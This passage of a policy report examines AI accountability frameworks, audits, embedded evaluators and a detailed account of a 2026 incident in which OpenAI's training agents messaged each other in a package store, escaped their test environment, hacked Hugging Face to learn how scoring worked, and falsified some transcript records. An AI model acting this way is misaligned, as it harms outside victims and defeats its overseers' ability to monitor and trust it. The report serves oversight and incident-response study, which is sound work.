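The file-clearing agent's permissions show how hard it is to find a single accountable party. The customer is accountable for identity and access management, but the software company, as application developer, is accountable for data connections and safety systems. Either could claim that the limit on deletions was the other's job. They could solve this by making the customer accountable for choosing which folders the agent may change, and the software company accountable for preventing it from changing any others.

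CoSAI is also inconsistent about the responsibilities of companies that supply platforms for building agents. It describes them as having primary responsibility for safety controls when agents use tools, with the application developer in support. But its table of duties makes the developer accountable for application safety systems and gives the platform supplier a supporting role.

The rule weakens further as agents become more independent. CoSAI uses six levels of autonomy, from L0, where a system only provides information, to L5, where people review the agent's decisions afterwards. At L2 and L3, where a person approves or supervises the agent's work, accountability for its behaviour shifts from the user to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer and the agent platform have "shared accountability", which the framework was supposed to replace. Agents at these two levels are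 also the most likely to do serious damage before anyone intervenes. CoSAI partly compensates by requiring more evidence for them, including tests of the kill switch every month or after each deployment.

Another weakness is that CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning even though the customer may choose the training data. A provider could reasonably refuse to accept responsibility for data it never saw.

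Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that existing shared responsibility models stop at the enterprise that uses the AI and overlook the team that implements it, which may make changes without documenting them. CoSAI's definition of an application developer seems broad enough to cover such a team, but a customer would still have to name the team in its own records. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) criticizes AI vendors for frequently classifying attacks as social engineering or user misuse and disclaiming responsibility. Customers can cite CoSAI's framework in response, because it makes model providers accountable for susceptibility to prompt injection.

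Customers cannot enforce that argument without a contract or a law. CoSAI leaves penalties and liability to regulation, contracts and company policy, and advises organisations to cover them in their agreements with vendors. An agreement between suppliers also does not bind the person who was harmed. CoSAI mentions a Canadian airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot contradicted the company's policy on bereavement fares. The customer could claim against the airline without first working out whose software was at fault.

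### Guidance, standards and certificates

CoSAI presents its framework as a complement to two older documents. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework sets out what an organisation should achieve under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. For the file-clearing agent, mapping would identify the danger to live files, measuring would test the limit, and managing would fix any failure. Governing covers the roles and policies that support the other three. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers.

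The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix is more detailed. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) covers controls in 18 domains and makes an application provider accountable for implementing controls in its own infrastructure and in the products it offers. This assigns responsibility for the limit on deletions more clearly than CoSAI's division does, because the software company built the agent.

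| Framework | Main question | Status | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | What should an organisation achieve? | Voluntary guidance | NIST issues no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How should it manage AI? | Voluntary standard with requirements | Certification bodies audit against it |
| AI Controls Matrix | Which controls does each kind of supplier need? | Voluntary catalogue | Suppliers can assess themselves |
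| CoSAI's framework | Who is accountable? | Voluntary guidance | CoSAI offers none |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means an outside auditor found that a company's system for managing AI met the standard within a stated scope. Auditors examine procedures and a sample of records, but they do not test every model, and a company can follow its procedures well and still make a bad decision. If Northfield's certificate covered only its hosted service, the software company would learn little from it about the weights it downloads and nothing about its own agent.

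Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. In 2026, its models got into outside organisations' systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. These facts are compatible because the certificate covered how Anthropic manages AI and did not guarantee how its models would behave.

CoSAI also suggests asking cloud and agent platforms for a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an independent accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. This report would be stronger evidence about the limit on deletions than a certificate, but only if the accountant tested that limit. A buyer should therefore check the scope of either document before relying on it, and could ask for the result of the dummy-file test.

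### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies a similar division between running controls and checking them to frontier developers. President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers:

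- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

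The accord creates no new legal duty. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. The auditor's task, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Under this wording, a weak control could pass because each company decides what it intends. For example, if the software company had meant its agent to have access to every folder, an auditor could find that the permissions were operating as intended on the day the agent deleted the live files.

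Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do this work, but the question is fair. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would help decide who may audit them through SAFA, the standards body they plan to create.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside checking began before the accord, when METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

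Embedded evaluators would work inside a company and see how it trains and monitors its models. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to give them access comparable to an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. The blogger thezvi quotes terms for all four in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

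| Assessor | Task | Extent | Important limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI selects the staff they may interview |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the scope of a second assessment, of monitoring, is not settled | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
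| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; about eight more planned for early 2027 | No publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study models' inner workings to monitor and debug training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms offer some protection. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still disclose the refusal.

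The assessors still have far less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who lacks prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

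Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people who it said had broken its rules on sensitive information. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whoever is right, if employees fear dismissal, interviews with them are poor evidence that nothing is wrong.

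Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls too much of the process and gives each assessor different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms largely support this objection. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents the pilots as supporting its commitments under the accord. The pilots cover only part of what the accord describes. Apollo's work on detection and METR's possible second assessment come closest to checking whether controls work. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting, and thezvi notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

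OpenAI's pilots have barely started. Even Transluce, with the shortest of the stated terms, could not finish its six weeks before late December.

### Anthropic's evaluator and the right to publish

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already have a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

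The classic warning about such ties is Enron, an American energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud. Accenture will not necessarily do the same, but an evaluator independent of Anthropic's business would be more credible. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

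Control over publication matters as much as access. Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Yet Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

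Developers reasonably worry that an evaluator who studies one company's training methods could later work for a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. This would protect secrets without affecting the findings. Letting companies approve the findings is much harder to justify, since a company could remove a conclusion that contains no secrets.

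### Audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the accord by legally requiring independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, so nobody can yet judge its audits. Their value will depend on what the auditor measures. An audit that only compares a company's conduct with its own safety framework can be no stricter than that framework, but it would at least check whether the company follows it, which OpenAI's four pilots do not do.

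The requirement may not last if Congress overrides state law, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have done.

Auditors can also answer some questions much better than others. They can give a definite, reproducible answer about whether an agent's account can delete a live file, but not about whether a model would ever deceive its developer. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results show much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford University, adds that results become less reliable as tests move from single models to groups of agents. A law can require both kinds of check now, but an auditor's report on permissions deserves much more public confidence than a general finding that a model is safe.

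### Whether frameworks change behaviour

There is little evidence that governance frameworks prevent incidents. CoSAI claims that clear accountability "eliminates finger-pointing", but offers no trial or comparison. The success measures for the first month of its implementation plan include mapping all of a company's AI systems to the five layers and sorting its vendors into categories. A company could do both without removing any unnecessary permissions.

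There is somewhat stronger evidence that the accord changed something, because OpenAI signed up its four assessors within seven weeks. But Altman had promised embedded evaluators before the accord, and OpenAI was under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face break-in. In November, California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. Those allegations have not been tested in court. The effect of the accord, a two-page voluntary document, is hard to separate from that of lawsuits, investigations and bad publicity.

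A better test would follow companies that adopt the same framework at different times. Researchers could measure how many agents have permissions they never use, how long it takes to withdraw those permissions, and how often an outside tester gets past a limit. If these figures improved after each company adopted the framework, and not before, that would be reasonable evidence that the work was worthwhile.

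### The case for and against industry rules

Critics told CNBC that letting AI companies write their own rules is like asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. The companies choose their evaluators, negotiate the evaluators' access and, in some cases, pay for the evaluation. Koivula and Tlaie cite research that found such incentives systematically biased financial audits in management's favour. The evaluators are also small organisations, so losing one large developer's business could threaten their survival.

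The best argument for industry rules is that the technology changes quickly and the developers know most about it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warned that premature regulation could be badly designed and that research could take decades to mature. He proposed that companies try out imperfect safety practices early and keep revising them. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, but his argument fits much of what happened. METR examined internal models from four competing developers months before any American law required an outside audit, and CoSAI has published guidance on agents while many legal duties are still some way off.

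Early industry rules can also develop into something stronger. After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect steam boilers. It became the first TÜV, part of a system that now inspects products ranging from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie offer this as a model for AI. But the association also insured the boilers, which gave it a financial reason to find faults before they caused an explosion. An AI evaluator that depends on a developer for access and future work has nearly the opposite incentive.

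Karnofsky suggests judging voluntary practices by how often companies revise them and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This is a fair test, but a company can also weaken a promise when revising it. OpenAI committed to "employee-like access" in September, but by November the commitment covered only selected staff and excluded Slack. No outsider could hold OpenAI to the original version.

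The industry's speed and expertise justify letting it write the technical parts, such as how to restrict an agent's permissions and test the limit, but not letting a developer choose its own auditor, decide what the auditor may see or approve the report. A public body could take over these decisions without designing any controls. Developers could pay into a common fund that this body would use to hire auditors, so that no auditor would lose income by reporting bad news.

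## How the four scopes meet, overlap and leave gaps

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved all four areas and is probably the best-documented incident of its kind. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team from METR and Redwood Research each published an account. The accounts show that people inside OpenAI had seen much of the dangerous behaviour weeks earlier, but that the information was slow to reach those who could act on it.

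### Who knew what, and when

In May, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving each other messages in Artifactory, a software package store that OpenAI ran on its own network. Late that month, an internal team noticed the messages and saw that agents had reached the internet without permission. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the next stage in July did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

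On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to the test and found agents using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity made Artifactory unavailable, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, preserved its contents and reported the flaw to JFrog, Artifactory's maker. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

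The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. The company detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and told the public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system, but the company could not identify the model. It thought the model might be a commercial one with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight one.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only to ask, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents' activity on its own network, but nobody had yet connected that activity with Hugging Face. A day later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and its investigators had found the name of OpenAI's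 Artifactory server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

By then, nine days had passed since the break-in began and 23 since the June alert. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on its own network, but the two companies confirmed the link to Hugging Face by comparing evidence.

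### What each area might have added

The table lists what each area could have contributed at each step. This analysis is made in hindsight, and nobody can know whether those contributions would have prevented the break-in.

| Step | A report | A security control | A record of the model | A named owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: a team sees the messages and internet access | Internal near-miss report to the security team | Stop agents from writing to the package store | Mark every model trained while the message board was open | Decides whether training may continue |
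| 27 June: first security alert | Warning to other developers that run similar tests | Automatic pause | Link the test to the sightings in May | Can stop the test without the testers' consent |
| 5–7 July: repair and restart | Notice to JFrog, which OpenAI gave | Attack the new limits before restarting | List the models likely to repeat the behaviour | Accepts the remaining risk in writing |
| 11–16 July: break-in and disclosure | Hugging Face circulates the intruder's traces | A second, independent limit on outgoing connections | Trace the agents to OpenAI | Answers questions from possible victims |
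| 17–20 July: the companies connect their cases | Compare evidence on the 17th | Stop all similar tests at once | List every running copy of the model | Tells the victims |

An internal report in late May would probably have taken the least effort of these measures. An industry exchange cannot pass on a warning that one team has not shared with another in the same company.

On 27 June, the responders already had the most important facts, so the problem was mainly governance. A named owner might have stopped the test, but might also have made the same decision as the on-call staff. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they cannot conclusively dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes. That should help more than naming an owner, because staff no longer need proof of danger to stop a test.

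A training record could have helped before the restart. The agents that set up a new message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was open. Rebuilding Artifactory removed the old messages, but not anything the model had learned from using them. OpenAI also needed a better list of its models. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with this family of models, then found another version still running on 29 July.

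Hugging Face could not have used a model signature to find out whose agents it was dealing with, because a signature covers a model's files, not the requests an agent sends. GovAI calls for more reliable attribution of agents because of this gap.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to improve the monitor for its investigation. If the current system benefited from the same work, its success on this case is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

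An industry exchange would have had a more basic problem, because OpenAI belonged to the Frontier Model Forum and Hugging Face did not. Hugging Face later helped draft SAFE, but OpenAI has not joined the alliance that proposed it. Even now, neither exchange would connect the two companies unless SAFE accepted reports from outside that alliance.

### What the evidence could not settle

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best outside view of the agents' behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. They estimated that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

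Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timing. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents had also falsified the record of a command or its result. Every falsification the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler ones. They found no sign that agents had successfully deleted messages from the board, but could not rule that out either.

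The investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents to search it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that the model made errors, tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and might have deliberately misled the investigators. NIST, the NSA and CISA later recommended cross-checking with a model from a different family, a step that would have been particularly useful here.

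Hugging Face had a different kind of evidence, logs that the agents had left in an outside code sandbox. It recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions from them, according to the account skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The agents' purpose was harder to establish. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that they were trying to cheat the test. In its first statement, OpenAI said more specifically that they wanted the solutions.

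Wijk and colleagues drew a different explanation from the transcripts. Many agents already had a way to produce the required answers, but they believed the scoring software would reject an answer obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. A developer that read only the first accounts might have hidden its answer files better, which would have left this motive in place.

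The independent investigation did not cover the earlier warnings in any depth. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigation's formal period began on 26 June, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned repairs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, but that account relies on OpenAI's technical report. The public therefore has the least independent information about the decisions that governance work is supposed to improve.

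METR wants future investigations to go further by tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's planned changes address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This could take weeks or months. cep, a European think tank, objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that everything the public knows depends on two companies' willingness to disclose it, and points to independent investigators in aviation as a better model.

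### Five cases against the four areas

The Hugging Face incident suited the industry's definitions fairly well because it was a break-in. Other failures fit them less well.

| Case | Incident reporting | Model security | Provenance | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters an outside system | Covered more than once: SAFE's draft and the American agencies' voluntary channel | Covered: sandboxes, permissions and monitoring | Partly: identifies the model if its operator kept records | Covered: owners for permissions and shutdown |
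| Someone steals a model's weights | Covered: the Forum's "threats" category and the EU code of practice | Covered: RAND's levels and the SL5 draft | Partly: can help identify a copy | Covered: the developer must choose and check a security level |
| Someone alters a model file | Partly: the Forum and MITRE accept reports, but a user may have no duty to send one | Covered: supply chain controls | Covered: signatures and hashes | Partly: the user must make someone responsible for checking |
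| A dataset carries a false licence | Left out of both industry exchanges | Left out | Covered by several formats, but they record the supplier's claim | Partly: contracts and approval of purchases |
| An unaltered model gives harmful medical advice | Partly: public databases, and EU law if the harm is serious | Mostly left out | Partly: identifies the version | Covered on paper: duties for developers and users |

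An agent entering an outside system falls under more reporting schemes than any other case. Its developer might report it to SAFE, the American agencies and the European Commission, each with its own definition of an incident and its own deadline.

Theft of model weights fits the Forum's agreement well but SAFE less well. SAFE's listed triggers concern what an AI system does, so a theft by a person might not meet any of them, although the Linux Foundation describes SAFE as open to AI security incidents in general. The EU code that OpenAI signed gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to The Next Web. That deadline would probably apply to stolen weights.

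Model security and provenance overlap usefully on the altered file. Security controls make it harder for an attacker to replace the file, and a signature lets the user notice the change. But if a user rejects the file without telling the platform that hosts it, the next person may download it without checking the signature.

The false licence has the opposite problem. The Data Provenance Standards, SPDX and other formats all include a licence field, so a supplier could enter the same false claim in each. If one buyer discovers that the claim is false, no industry exchange has a clear duty to warn the others. A simple remedy would be to require suppliers to keep a list of buyers and notify them all of any correction.

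The gap is widest when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, such as telling a patient to take twice the safe dose of a medicine. No attacker is involved, the model's signature is valid and the chatbot has not entered anyone's system. SAFE's triggers do not apply, and one dangerous answer is probably not severe enough for the Forum's agreement. CoSAI's division of duties would make the application developer accountable for the chatbot's safety systems, but the developer would still need doctors to test the answers. Someone could also report the flaw through FLARE-AI if they recognised that the advice was wrong.

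How an incident is classified can matter as much as the behaviour itself. OpenAI handled the Hugging Face case under its security incident procedures but treated the takeover of the German wiki more like a research finding, and the wiki case took much longer to become public.

### How the areas depend on each other

A report is much less useful if it does not identify the system involved. The OECD's monitor has at least three entries that appear to describe the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol among the models. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) combines the event with others involving Meta and Anthropic. *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* (2026) attributes it to a new mode of OpenAI's coding agent. A researcher counting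 entries could record three incidents and blame the wrong product for one of them.

The main reports also use different names for the principal model. OpenAI calls it "IM1" in one document and an "internal-only research model" in another, while Wijk and colleagues call it "HPIM". OpenAI could publish a hash of each version's weights without revealing the weights. Other reports could then refer to exactly the same version, even if its commercial name changed or it never had one.

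The content of a report affects what security teams fix first. OpenAI's notices to JFrog worked well as reports of software flaws. Willison (2026) notes that one release of Artifactory lists eight numbered flaws credited to OpenAI. But a flaw report describes what is wrong with the supplier's software, and the larger problem was that agents would use almost any shared service to communicate. OpenAI closed the known route in early July, and agents found another within days. A report on the agents' behaviour would have given OpenAI more reason to separate them from shared services altogether.

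Governance needs evidence from the other three areas. An auditor judging the decision of 27 June would need the alert, a description of the limits then in force and a record of which models were running. With only the alert, the auditor could not tell whether the staff had ignored an obvious danger or reasonably trusted a barrier that later failed.

Incident reporting, in turn, depends on security and governance. The falsified transcripts show that incident evidence is only as reliable as the security of the system that records it. Governance matters because someone has to be responsible for sending reports. OpenAI now plans to specify who decides whether to pause a test, notify affected parties and allow work to restart.

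### Links and duplication between the bodies

Several frontier developers take part in more than one body, but Cisco and IBM probably connect more of the work than any of them. Both are founding members of the Alliance, provide co-chairs for CoSAI and have worked on the OASIS data provenance standard.

Some of the projects also share a host. The Linux Foundation hosts the Alliance, OpenSSF, Akrites and SPDX, while OASIS hosts CoSAI and the data provenance committee. This makes cooperation easier, but it does not let one project use another's confidential information. For example, a member of the Forum may use what it learns there only for the permitted purposes, so its engineers could not simply pass a jailbreak to colleagues working on SAFE.

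The strongest technical links are in provenance. CoSAI builds on OpenSSF's signing format and SLSA framework, so developers do not have to choose between competing signature formats from the two groups.

Links between the incident exchanges are much weaker. The Frontier Model Forum wants its information sharing to remain interoperable with other initiatives, but its brief names no partner or common format. The Linux Foundation's proposal for SAFE invites standards organisations to comment but doesn't mention the Forum or CoSAI. Neither document announces a liaison agreement, which would let the bodies attend each other's meetings or exchange drafts.

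Different vocabularies add to the problem. The Alliance divides an agent system into seven layers, SAFE would review incidents across a different list of seven, and CoSAI uses five. If a network rule fails to block an agent, one person might file the failure under "enforcement", another under "runtime environments" and a third under "platform". A short table translating between the lists would make the bodies' findings easier to combine, and they could produce one without agreeing on a new framework.

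Some duplication is harmless. Two groups can test the same sandbox and find different weaknesses, and SPDX and CycloneDX can both include a model's hash. Duplicate reporting is a bigger problem because the engineers trying to contain an incident may have to describe it several times.

### Specialised bodies or a single one

A single body would be simpler for people reporting problems. A small company that discovers an altered model file may not know whether it has a security incident, a provenance problem or both. A body that took all reports could decide that for the company. It could also recognise when a victim's unidentified intruder and a developer's missing agent belong to the same case. OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered such a connection partly by chance.

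But the four areas need different people and different levels of secrecy. Researchers should be able to search dataset licences freely, while a working jailbreak should reach only those who can fix it. The Forum's argument for a narrow scope is convincing on this point.

A combined body that wrote the security controls, certified the companies that used them and investigated those companies' failures would also have a reason to blame the companies and protect its own controls. Aviation separates these tasks. The case for a single organisation is therefore strongest in investigation, which requires evidence from all four areas and the authority to demand it. That organisation should not write the industry's standards or depend on the companies for access.

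For the rest, the specialised bodies could share an incident number and a few basic facts, including the system involved, the time, the type of event and a contact. Software security already has a similar shared system, CVE, which numbers publicly known flaws such as the eight in Artifactory. Many organisations can assign CVE numbers, and each supplier still repairs its own software. FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports could carry a comparable number for AI flaws and incidents.

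An incident number would have to be usable before anyone knew which model was responsible. Hugging Face could have opened a numbered record on 16 July for an unknown intruder, and OpenAI another on 19 July for the activity on its own network. Once the companies compared evidence the next day, they would have needed to merge the two records and keep the earlier number pointing to the merged one.
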